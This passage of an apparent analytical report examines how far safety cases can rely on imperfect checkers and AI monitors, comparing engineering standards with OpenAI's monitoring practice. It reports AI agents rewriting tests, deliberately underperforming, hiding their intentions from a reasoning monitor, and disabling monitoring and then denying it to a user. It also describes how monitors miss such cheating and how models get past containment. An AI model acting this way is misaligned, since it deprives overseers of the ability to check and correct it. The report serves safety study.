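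With a cap on retries, a problem that reaches the cap can go to a person. But people can easily get round the cap by accident, either by rewording the request and restarting the count, or by resubmitting the same design to an AI reviewer whose answers vary between readings. If each reading had an independent 37.5% chance of missing a flaw, a flawed design would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean report in five readings. The cap therefore has to cover repeated readings as well as new designs.

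### Repairing only what the reviewer reports

Most makers repair a rejected design rather than replace it. The flaws that remain are the ones the reviewer is worst at finding, so the reviewer's recall falls each round.

Take a design with five omissions and five other errors. The reviewer finds a third of omissions and eleven twelfths of other errors, and the maker repairs everything it reports. If the reviewer reads each version afresh, the average results are:

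| Reading | Flaws present | Flaws found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6.25 | 0.63 |
| Second | 3.75 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Third | 2.26 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

A maker who assumed that all three readings had the same recall as the first would expect 0.5 flaws to remain (10 × 0.375³). The actual average is 1.5. The second reading finds 40% of the flaws left by the first, the same share that an identical second reviewer would find. Even 40% is optimistic, because a reviewer that reacts to each step the same way every time finds nothing new on later readings.

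The same thing can happen more slowly across a whole company. Suppose the maker's designers read the reviewer's reports and learn to avoid the mistakes it catches, so that a new design has five omissions but only one other error. Each design now has six flaws instead of ten, but the reviewer's recall on their work has fallen to 0.43, so the average number of flaws left after review has only fallen from 3.75 to 3.42. If the safety case still uses a recall of 0.63, it counts the designers' improvement twice.

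During a training run at OpenAI, a monitor flagged cases where the model exploited bugs in its training tasks to get a reward it hadn't earned, and researchers used these flags to decide which bugs to fix. Baker and colleagues worried that fixing only the bugs the monitor found might gradually favour cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though they had seen no evidence of this.

The monitor had caught 95% of instances of two common cheats. Researchers could calculate this figure only because both cheats left recognisable text in the code, so a simple search could find every instance. The figure is weak evidence of the monitor's recall for cheats that nobody knew to search for, which are the ones that would survive this kind of repair.

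The maker can plant new flaws in the repaired design and measure recall again, but the new flaws have to resemble those that remain. If the engineers reuse the mix from the first trial, which was one-fifth omissions, the reviewer will score about 0.80 again, however poor it is at finding the remaining flaws. In the example, nearly nine in ten of the flaws present at the second reading are omissions, so the new set should be mostly omissions, including kinds the reviewer missed before. The engineers can still plant only flaws they can think of.

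### Penalising bad intentions

Selection and repair don't change the work's author unless the author learns from the reports. Reinforcement learning directly changes the model that writes the work, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If part of the reward depends on getting past a checker, the model can earn that part by making fewer flaws or by making flaws the checker misses. Both earn the same reward, so the model will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

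Training can shift the balance between sound work and undetected flaws by changing how often a model produces each. Retrying only filters what the model already produces, so it leaves those rates unchanged.

Baker and colleagues tested this by giving an agent small programs with failing tests and rewarding it when all the tests passed. They told it not to change the tests but left it able to do so. To detect cheating without relying on the monitor, they restored the original tests and checked whether the program still passed them.

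An agent trained only to pass the tests cheated more as training went on, but it plainly stated its intention to cheat in its written reasoning, and the monitor's recall approached 100%. A second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. It cheated less than the first agent and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor's recall fell to nearly zero because the agent no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

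Suppose, with invented figures, that the first agent cheats on 40 tasks in 100 and the monitor catches 39, while the second cheats on 20 and the monitor catches none. A developer who had only the monitor would conclude that training had eliminated cheating, when training had only halved it. Baker and colleagues could detect cheating that the monitor missed because they had a separate test for it. They note that developers may not have such a test for more complicated tasks.

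The monitor in this experiment saw only the agent's reasoning, not its actions, and the cheating was simple. A monitor that also saw the agent edit the tests would presumably have caught much of it. Early in training, penalising bad intentions was a clear improvement, producing a more capable agent that cheated no more than the one trained without the penalty. But it is hard to know when to stop, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning and advised "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

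A developer that keeps the checker out of the reward gives up some real improvement in the model, and doing so doesn't remove every pressure on the model's reasoning. Rewarding short reasoning to save money may leave the monitor less to read. If users see summaries of the reasoning and choose the answers they prefer, their choices may also affect how later models reason. People respond to rewards too, so a pump maker that paid its designers a bonus for each clean report would be training them to get past its reviewer.

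### A model that is harder to monitor

Miss rates can also rise when nobody trains a model against its checker. OpenAI tracks this with a set of tests described by Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends on both whether the model includes the information the monitor needs and whether the monitor understands it.

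In one kind of test, researchers give the model an impossible coding task. If its program passes the tests anyway, it must have cheated, and they check whether the monitor noticed. In another, they add a hint to a question, measure how much the hint changes the model's answers, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model. The usual score is

monitorability = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

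A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The tests correctly flagged models that researchers had deliberately trained under pressure on their reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused no material decline in the models of the time. Early in 2026, OpenAI published another encouraging result, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control its written reasoning should be less able to hide anything there.

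GPT-6 Astra overturned both results within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test asked the models to follow instructions about the style or content of their reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

When nobody had asked the models to hide anything, a monitor that read only their reasoning and a monitor that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of this drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and the gap mostly closed when its reasoning was longer. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but still did worse than the other two. In AISI's test of a later model, by contrast, showing the monitor the reasoning raised its miss rate from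 19% to 51%.

The difference was much larger when OpenAI told the models to underperform secretly on a multiple-choice test. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers but less than 11% of Astra's. In sabotage tests, however, a sensitive monitor that saw the whole record missed almost no sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which it was told to evade them, and that in other tests it broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol.

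OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, so this doesn't appear to be a repeat of the 2025 experiment. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. For a safety case, the cause matters less than the fact that a reassuring measurement no longer held for the next model.

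The fall also weakens some of the evidence that Astra behaves well. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and a monitor judging from the models' written reasoning flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. These counts alone can't rule out the possibility that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 37% of Astra's, in which case both models would have had about 91 and Astra would be no better than Sol on this measure.

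Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. In a test that OpenAI built after training Astra, the models faced a barrier such as a refused login. Sol looked for a way round it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. But Astra mentions more often than Sol that it may be in a test, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than Sol's.

The obvious remedy is to measure again whenever the model changes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) commits OpenAI to reporting monitorability for future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. It also makes sense to measure again when the monitor changes, since a recall figure describes a particular monitor reading a particular model's work.

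New measurements have their own problems. Misbehaviour becomes harder to study as models behave better. Astra so rarely attacked a decoy system on its own that OpenAI had to instruct it to, and a model following such an instruction may leave different traces from one acting on its own. A model might also influence the measurement. In one test on impossible coding tasks, the monitor's recall fell when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, but did not rise when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable.

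### A checker kept in reserve

A held-out checker is one that the maker never uses to select, repair or train the work it checks. The larger set of tests in Stroebl and colleagues' study was held out, and they note that the errors would have been invisible if they had used the standard tests both to accept solutions and to score them. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether users can trick Astra into giving harmful help. Half of the attacks in its fixed test sets came from an automated attacker it had not used to produce training data.

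A held-out checker can be useful even if it is no better than the original. Suppose the pump's maker gives some accepted designs to a second reviewer that has the same weaknesses as the first and catches 40% of the flaws the first missed. If 13.8% of accepted designs are flawed, the second reviewer will report a flaw in about 5.5% of them. If retrying has raised the flawed share to 88%, it will report a flaw in about 35% of them. The maker would notice that difference after a few dozen designs, without knowing either reviewer's exact recall.

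The held-out checker can't reveal flaws in a blind spot it shares with the first reviewer. If both miss every unstated assumption, the maker could train a model until all its remaining flaws were unstated assumptions, and both reviewers would return clean reports. Holding out a different kind of checker, such as a bench test of the finished pump, therefore helps. Baker and colleagues detected cheating by running the original tests, which worked no matter what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

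Held-out checkers also become less informative with repeated use. If the maker discards every design that fails the second reviewer and tries again, the second reviewer becomes part of the selection process. Choosing between checkers has the same effect. Suppose the maker tries ten versions of an AI reviewer on the same 60 planted flaws and keeps the one with the best score. If each version has an independent 80% chance of catching any flaw, the winner will score about 88% by luck alone. The maker should test the winner on new flaws before putting a figure in the safety case.

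Guan and colleagues found a similar error in their own results. One test had appeared to show monitorability falling late in a training run. They had kept only the questions where an instruction seemed to change the model's answers, but late in training many of those changes were due to chance, so the monitor had nothing to detect. They now use one part of the data to choose the questions and another to calculate the score. With this method, too few valid questions remained late in the run to report a score, and the apparent fall disappeared.

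When a held-out checker finds a dangerous flaw in the pump, the maker has to repair it. The checker has then helped to shape the design, so a clean report from it on the repaired design is weaker evidence than a clean first report would have been. The maker must also find out why the original reviewer missed the flaw, look for similar flaws, and then have a checker that played no part in the repairs examine the result.

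## What standards require before a partial checker is relied on

Engineers relied on imperfect checkers long before AI models reviewed designs, and several industries have rules for when they may do so. In aviation, the rules depend mainly on which other checks the checker's result replaces, and for road vehicles they depend on what else would catch an error the checker misses. Only structural inspection routinely tests what share of defects a checker finds. None of these rules covers the infusion pump, which is regulated as a medical device, but they would differ widely in how they treat its reviewer, which has a recall of 0.80.

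### Aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, guidance published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards body. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools they use. A tool needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it works as intended, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. Compilers usually don't need qualification because developers test the compiled program anyway.

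How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm its errors could do. A checker usually gets the lightest level of qualification because it can only fail to detect an error that is already there, whereas a code generator can put a new error into the aircraft.

That changes if the developer also uses the checker's clean report to skip another step. Suppose an analyser searches code for possible divisions by zero. If it only replaces an engineer's search for them, one it misses may still show up when the developer tests the program with abnormal inputs. If the developer skips some of those tests because the analyser found nothing, the error may reach the aircraft. DO-178C requires stricter qualification in this case, but only for the two most critical levels of software. In the table, TQL-1 is the most demanding level of tool qualification and TQL-5 the least.

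| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool that could add an error | Checker that replaces one step | Checker whose result also justifies dropping other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do in the setting where it will run, then tests that it does. TQL-5 doesn't require evidence of how the tool was built. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, including detailed requirements and tests against them.

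Neither level involves measuring a miss rate. That is reasonable for an analyser with an exact job, such as reporting every division whose divisor could be zero, because a single miss in testing shows the tool doesn't meet its requirement. The pump's reviewer would fail any requirement of that kind, because it missed both omissions and other errors. The pump's maker could still use it under rules like these, as long as engineers also carried out every review the rules require. The reviewer would then need no qualification, because its clean report would not replace or reduce any of the required work.

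### Road vehicles

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. Engineers first record the tool's version, settings and intended use. They then decide whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or fail to detect one. If neither is possible, the tool needs no qualification. A checker that the safety work depends on can rarely be exempted on these grounds, because a malfunction could make it miss an error.

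For the other tools, the engineers judge how likely it is that something else in the process would prevent or detect the malfunction. If their confidence is high, the tool again needs no qualification. Medium confidence puts the tool at the second of three tool confidence levels, and anything lower puts it at the third.

A mediocre code analyser followed by thorough testing may therefore need no qualification, while an excellent one with no later check needs the most. This makes sense because what matters to a driver is whether an error gets past the whole process. But "high" and "medium" confidence have no numerical definitions, even though the difference between them decides whether anyone has to examine the tool. Engineers may also place high confidence in a later check that tends to miss the same errors as the tool. If the pump's maker added a second reviewer that caught only 40% of the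 flaws the first one missed, it would be hard to justify high confidence in that reviewer.

The standard also concerns malfunctions. On a strict reading, a checker that works as its manual describes but finds only 80% of flaws has not malfunctioned when it misses one. An engineer who follows the standard's steps carefully could therefore assess the tool's bugs without ever considering the flaws it misses in normal operation.

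ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of earlier use, an evaluation of how the tool was developed, validation of the tool itself, or development under a safety standard. For tools at the third confidence level, it recommends the last two most strongly when the vehicle's function is in one of the standard's two most critical classes. A record of earlier use counts only for the version used.

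### Ceilings on diagnostic coverage

ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems whose second edition appeared in 2010. IEC 61508 divides software tools into those that cannot affect the program, such as a text editor, those that check it, and those that help to produce it. The developer must have documentation for a checking tool and assess how much the project relies on it and what could happen if it failed. Only tools that help to produce the program need evidence that they do what their documentation describes, so a code analyser can meet these requirements without anyone having tested whether it finds errors.

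The standard is much stricter about diagnostics, the automatic tests a machine runs on its own hardware while it works. Their recall is called diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures detected / rate of all dangerous failures

IEC 61508 recommends a maximum coverage of 60%, 90% or 99% for each diagnostic technique. The pump might have a watchdog, a separate timer that stops the motor unless the main processor keeps resetting it. The maximum for a simple watchdog is 60%, because it triggers only when a reset comes too late and so misses a fault that makes the program repeat a short loop and reset the timer too often. The maker can claim 90% for a watchdog that also rejects early resets. To claim 99%, the maker has to combine the timing with a check that the program's steps ran in the right order.

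If the processor has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, these ceilings of 60%, 90% and 99% leave 400, 100 and 10 of them undetected. No technique can be credited with detecting 100%, the figure many plant operators in Kriescher's study effectively used for their proof tests.

A ceiling is useful because a maker's own trial will often overstate how well its diagnostics work. The maker might inject 300 faults, see the simple watchdog catch them all, and conclude from the rule of three that coverage is at least 99%. But its engineers chose those faults and may not have thought of the fast loop. The ceiling is based on a judgement about what the technique can detect in principle, so a larger trial of the same kind doesn't raise it.

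Coverage also affects how critical a job the hardware may do, because the standard sets limits based on the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. A complex component with no backup, such as a single microprocessor, doesn't qualify for any safety integrity level if its fraction is below 60%. It can qualify for level 1 at 60%, level 2 at 90%, and level 3 at 99%.

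Counting safe failures creates a loophole. Suppose a component has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and no safe ones, and its diagnostics detect 60. Its safe failure fraction is 60%. If the maker adds parts that have 300 safe failures per billion hours, such as needless pump stops, the fraction becomes (300 + 60)/400, or 90%. The component now qualifies for level 2, although 40 dangerous failures per billion hours still go undetected. The 2010 edition narrowed the loophole by excluding failures of parts that have no role in the safety function, and added another way to qualify, based on reliability data from the field.

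All these percentages apply to random hardware failures. For design mistakes, IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each integrity level, such as formal reviews or certain kinds of testing, but sets no coverage figure. The pump's reviewer looks for design mistakes, so its 0.80 would not belong in the calculation.

### Qualified inspections

The disappointing results of the PISC trials on reactor steel helped persuade Europe and the United States to test inspections before relying on them. European nuclear operators set up ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, in 1992. Under its method, the plant's owner first specifies the component, the kinds of defect that matter and the size at which an inspection has to find them. The inspection company then writes a procedure and a technical justification, which is an argument from physics, computer models and earlier experiments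 that the procedure will find those defects. The company also has to identify which settings, such as the angle of the ultrasonic beam, must stay within limits for the argument to hold.

A qualification body reviews the justification and runs practical trials. Trials of the procedure and equipment can be open, but trials of inspectors are blind. The body can belong to the plant owner's organisation as long as its staff are independent of the people who run the plant.

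The justification reduces the number of cracked specimens needed. If engineers can show from physics that a smooth, tilted crack returns the weakest echo, a few cracks of that kind can replace many easier ones. The drawback is that the qualification body judges whether the inspection is good enough but does not produce a probability of detection. Engineers need that probability to calculate a plant's risk, and ENIQ has since worked on ways to derive it. The method would also be hard to copy for an AI reviewer, because engineers understand how sound travels through steel, but nobody has a comparable theory of which missing hazards a language model will overlook.

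The American approach relies more on examinations. In the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), Appendix VIII of Section XI covers ultrasonic inspection of reactor components. The NRC made the appendix mandatory in a 1999 rule. In one version of the test for pipe welds, candidates examine 10 flawed and 20 sound sections. To pass, they must find at least 8 of the flaws with no more than 3 false alarms.

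Ten flaws are too few to measure a candidate's recall well. Ignoring false alarms, an inspector with a recall of only 0.60 would find at least 8 of the 10 about 17% of the time. A score of 8 supports a recall of at least 0.49 with 95% confidence. The test does ensure that inspectors have found real or realistic cracks using an approved procedure, and American rules also require them to practise every year on cracked specimens or data recorded from them. Delta's inspector, who couldn't remember ever finding a crack in a hub like the one that failed, would have benefited from such experience.

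NASA has stricter requirements for metal parts whose fracture could destroy a spacecraft or kill its crew. Its standard for inspecting them, NASA-STD-5009, is based on crack sizes that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. For common inspection methods, engineers may assume the sizes NASA publishes. Anyone who wants credit for finding smaller cracks has to demonstrate it, for example by finding 29 out of 29.

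The pump reviewer's 48 out of 60 is the same proportion as the 8 out of 10 that passes ASME's test, but it falls far short of passing NASA's. The two tests may differ partly because a reactor weld will probably be inspected again, while a spacecraft part may not be.

When an inspection finds no cracks, NASA lets engineers conclude only that the part has none larger than the size the inspection has been shown to detect. They must then assume that the part has a crack of exactly that size in the worst place, and show that it would survive four times its service life with that crack.

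### Six shared conditions

Taken together, these standards point to six conditions for relying on a partial checker, though no standard is strong on all six. Somebody has to define what the checker is for, and there has to be evidence of its recall within that scope. A clean report should be given no more weight than this evidence supports. People independent of the work's author should do the checking or assess it. Another safeguard should limit the harm from whatever the checker misses. When the checker or its use changes, somebody has to renew the evidence.

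| Condition | Where it is strongest | Where it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | ENIQ: named component, defects and sizes | IEC 61508, checking tools: general documentation of the tool is enough |
| Evidence of recall | NASA: 90% with 95% confidence | DO-330 and ISO 26262 require no miss rate, and IEC 61508 requires no test of a checking tool |
| Credit limited to the evidence | NASA: only cracks above the demonstrated size; IEC 61508: ceilings on coverage | ASME: a pass is compatible with a recall near one half |
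| Independence | ENIQ: separate qualification body; IEC 61508: outside organisation for the highest integrity level | DO-178C, two lower levels in the table above: developers may verify their own work |
| Another barrier | NASA: the part survives with the missed crack in it | DO-178C: developers may drop other checks if they qualify the tool more strictly |
| Renewed evidence after change | ISO 26262: a record of use covers one version only | None deals with work that changes because people select it to pass |

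The standards for software tools are weakest on recall, partly because they treat a checker as a program that either works or has a bug. That suits a tool that counts which lines of code a test has run, but not one that works as designed and still misses a fifth of the flaws. Inspection standards are the better model for AI reviewers because they started from the fact that every inspector misses something.

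For the pump, the six conditions narrow the claim "the reviewer finds 80% of flaws" to one that excludes omissions. Within that scope, the reviewer found 44 of 48 flaws, which supports a recall of at least 0.82 with 95% confidence. The maker could reasonably let the reviewer replace an engineer's second reading for wrong signs and units, as long as bench tests would catch many of the remaining errors. A clean report from the reviewer should not replace any check for missing hazards. The maker would measure recall again whenever it changed the reviewer, and after its designers had learned to avoid the mistakes the reviewer catches.

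### OpenAI's safety cases for training and monitoring

AI developers have no standard of this kind yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Until then, the nearest equivalent is the guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 for safety cases in frontier training. Their recommendations include live monitoring with high recall, alerts that can page somebody and pause a run automatically, and records of agents' activity that nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that would block further training.

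OpenAI went further in October, after two of its agents had weakened the monitoring in systems they were working on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that, under the company's plan, each type of workload will need its own safety case for monitoring, and a system will shut down any workload that lacks one.

This plan should help most with scope. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of training and evaluations with tools only for models at least as capable as Sol, and of every use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run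 on hold over cyber risks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, needed no misalignment monitoring. In several cases, agents also launched new deployments with monitoring turned off, so OpenAI was still monitoring the agents but not the deployments they had launched.

Under the October plan, a workload that nobody has considered has no valid safety case, so it stops. This is a much safer default than letting it run until somebody notices, but it works only if the system that terminates workloads tracks every workload, including those that agents launch.

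Evidence of recall is the weakest part. "High recall" is a goal, and neither account of the October plan gives a miss rate at which a monitoring safety case would fail. OpenAI could set that rate for the kinds of misbehaviour it already knows, because it can test its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. A monitor that caught 29 out of 29 independent examples of one kind would meet NASA's standard for that kind. Passing wouldn't show how well the monitor catches other kinds, but outsiders would know what the safety case claimed.

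Without such a figure, it is also hard to decide how much weight to give a clean monitoring record. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises AI companies for promising to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" without defining one. Its main example is the long-running model that OpenAI paused. OpenAI restored access weeks later, and the post argues that the company had no formal standard for doing so. OpenAI had tested the new monitor by replay, but its account gives no threshold that the monitor had to meet. The one exception the post finds in the industry is protecting a model's weights from theft, for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organisation.

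Independence has improved but is still limited. Under the guidelines, as described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but they and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

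OpenAI brought in outside assessors in November, signing agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess several claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. This is close to the question of what the monitors miss. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreement with Apollo provides for two published reports, whereas a European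 qualification body can also withhold its approval from an inspection.

One of the October incidents shows a more basic problem with independence. A user had asked an Astra agent to copy part of one program into another, and the agent had instructions never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a second agent, it loosened that instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate". The agents removed the monitor and replaced a test that checked that monitoring was on with one that the new program could pass only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked, Astra denied having removed the monitor.

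No industrial standard would let the author of a piece of work rewrite its acceptance test. All internal Codex use at OpenAI has to pass through an AI reviewer called Auto-Review, which OpenAI has since updated to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. This is a sensible fix, but Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, and Help Net Security gives no figure for how often it succeeds.

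OpenAI does best at providing other barriers. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines. OpenAI explained in its November post that it relies more on these barriers during training, when it knows least about how a model behaves, and more on the model's alignment after release. Each move to a new stage needs a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, which also partly renews the evidence after a change. Monitoring also takes extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at about 20% of what the monitored models used.

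### Systems that change every few weeks

An AI developer could object that none of these conditions suits its systems. Fatigue cracks in steel look much as they did thirty years ago, so a trial on old cracks still provides some evidence about new ones. AI models change every few weeks, and they fail in ways nobody has seen before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about risk management as a whole, arguing that most AI standards predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems, and that the science is changing too fast for a stable consensus to form. OpenAI accepts that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

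The objection is right that recall measured on one model can be badly wrong for the next, as the fall in monitorability from Sol to Astra showed. The six conditions already require giving such figures less credit for this reason. NASA's engineers don't know whether a part contains a crack, so they assume it contains one that the inspection would miss and design the part to survive it. A developer can likewise give a monitor no credit for catching unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and ask whether the remaining barriers would be enough.

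Ziosi and colleagues also found that some new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. This finding does not support relying more on the new practices and less on the established ones.

Another approach is to adjust how much a system relies on a checker as evidence comes in. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend this for robots and other systems that take plans or judgements from a language model. In one of their examples, taken from an earlier experiment, GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of them invalid. It caught only 7 of the invalid plans, a recall of 16%, and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A plan it accepted still had a 41% chance of being invalid, compared with 45% before the check. A system that kept this record could replace GPT-4 with a program that checks plans against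 the rules. It could also give older results less weight than recent ones, which helps when the model keeps changing.

This approach needs someone to find the misses. Suppose a monitor catches 50 of 100 incidents, and the company later learns of only 5 of the other 50. The company would then count 50 catches and 5 misses, an apparent recall of 91%, and rely on the monitor more when it should rely on it less. Samani and Atkeson treat rare but serious errors separately, recommending an independently verified mechanism that stops the system from carrying them out.

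Developers can also limit how much they approve at a time. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI restored access for a small group of staff, under monitoring and with the ability to pause the model again. A safety case for such limited use has to support a much smaller claim than one for a public release, so a weaker monitor may be enough. Approving use in stages also fits the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should cover a system's whole life. The approach works if failures appear early and start small. It offers less protection against a model that behaves well until it has more access, or against a first failure as large as the break-in at Hugging Face.

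Part of the objection still stands, because the other barriers are imperfect too. Unlike a crack in steel, a model can look for weaknesses in what surrounds it, and OpenAI's models have found ways past their containment more than once. A developer that doesn't rely on its monitor to catch unfamiliar misbehaviour therefore still has to show that its containment would hold. Its main evidence comes from red-teaming, in which its strongest models try to break out. Red-teaming is also a partial checker, so if the models fail to break out, that result has to meet the same six conditions.

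## Writing the remaining misses into the safety case

The pump's maker now knows what its reviewer tends to miss. The approver needs that information in the safety case, next to the claims it weakens. Admitting in the introduction that no review is perfect doesn't help, because that applies equally to every claim.

### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is a method of writing safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that launched it, proposed recording each such doubt in the case, along with what the developers did about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) set out how to do this in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, where they call a reason to doubt part of the case a defeater.

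A defeater can cast doubt on a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the pump's safety case includes the claim that the motor code has no wrong signs, and the evidence is the reviewer's clean report. "Line 212 has a wrong sign" casts doubt on the claim. "The reviewer read last month's version of the code" casts doubt on the evidence. "The reviewer misses some wrong signs" casts doubt on the inference, and a known miss rate belongs in a defeater of this third kind.

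Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing this step in two parts so that nobody overlooks it. The evidence first supports a claim about what somebody measured, here that the reviewer returned a clean report on a particular version of the code. That claim then supports a more useful one, that the code has no wrong signs. They show how the second part can fail with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures were a misleading guide to where armour was needed because they left out the planes that had crashed, which had heavy engine damage. Similarly, a clean report leaves out any flaws that the reviewer can't see.

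One way to judge how well evidence supports a claim is to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In its trial, the pump's reviewer missed 4 of 48 errors other than omissions. If the code has one such error, the chance of a clean first report is about 8%, and if it has none, a clean report is certain. A clean report is therefore 12 times as likely for code without such an error. The reviewer missed omissions 8 times out of 12, so for an omission the ratio is only 1.5. A clean report is fairly good evidence against an error such as a wrong sign but almost no evidence against an omission such as a missing hazard, so the safety case needs a separate claim for each kind of error.

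While a defeater is open, Assurance 2.0 marks the claim it attacks as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. It doesn't mark them false, since a reviewer that can miss a wrong sign hasn't necessarily missed one. The developers can close the defeater by refuting it, for example by running the pump at every rate a nurse can enter and measuring the flow. If that test finds a wrong sign, they have to fix the code and change the case to match. If the remaining risk is small enough, they can instead accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby advise keeping closed defeaters on record, because later readers may well have the same doubts.

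### How much doubt can stay

Before anyone accepts a doubt, someone must assess its risk, meaning how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm would follow. Bloomfield and Rushby compare that risk with a threshold. A doubt is significant if its risk alone exceeds the threshold, and the developers must remove or reduce it. A doubt is minor if its risk is below the threshold but many doubts like it could exceed the threshold together. A doubt is negligible if even many like it would together stay below the threshold.

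Minor doubts therefore need counting. For example, a program that analyses code may raise alarms it can't resolve, which people then read and dismiss as false. Each dismissal leaves a minor doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such doubts might be acceptable, but not 100. If people are wrong about 1% of the alarms they dismiss (an invented figure), 10 dismissals leave 0.1 real bugs on average and 100 leave one. Bloomfield and Rushby propose collecting statistics on how reliably people judge these alarms, which amounts to measuring a miss rate.

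Doubts about the pump's reviewer can build up in the same way. If 30 claims each rest on one of its clean reports, and each report has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous error, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 30%. An approver who read the claims one at a time would see each small doubt but not the combined risk.

Adding up doubts like this is safe even if they are related. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general version:

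P(claim is false) ≤ P(gap in the argument) + P(faulty evidence) + P(misapplied step)

For the pump, a gap in the argument might be a fifth way to overdose a patient that nobody listed. Faulty evidence would include a clean report on code that contains a sign error. A misapplied step might use test results from a pump with a different motor. If the maker puts the probabilities of these three problems at 5%, 2% and 1%, the chance that the claim is false is at most 8%. But if somebody actually suspects a step is wrong, the developers must investigate it rather than record it as a residual doubt.

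The reviewer has a poor record of catching omissions, so the list of hazards may well be incomplete. The maker therefore needs another way to look for missing hazards, such as a hazard analysis by engineers and nurses.

### A cyber-misuse case that got stuck

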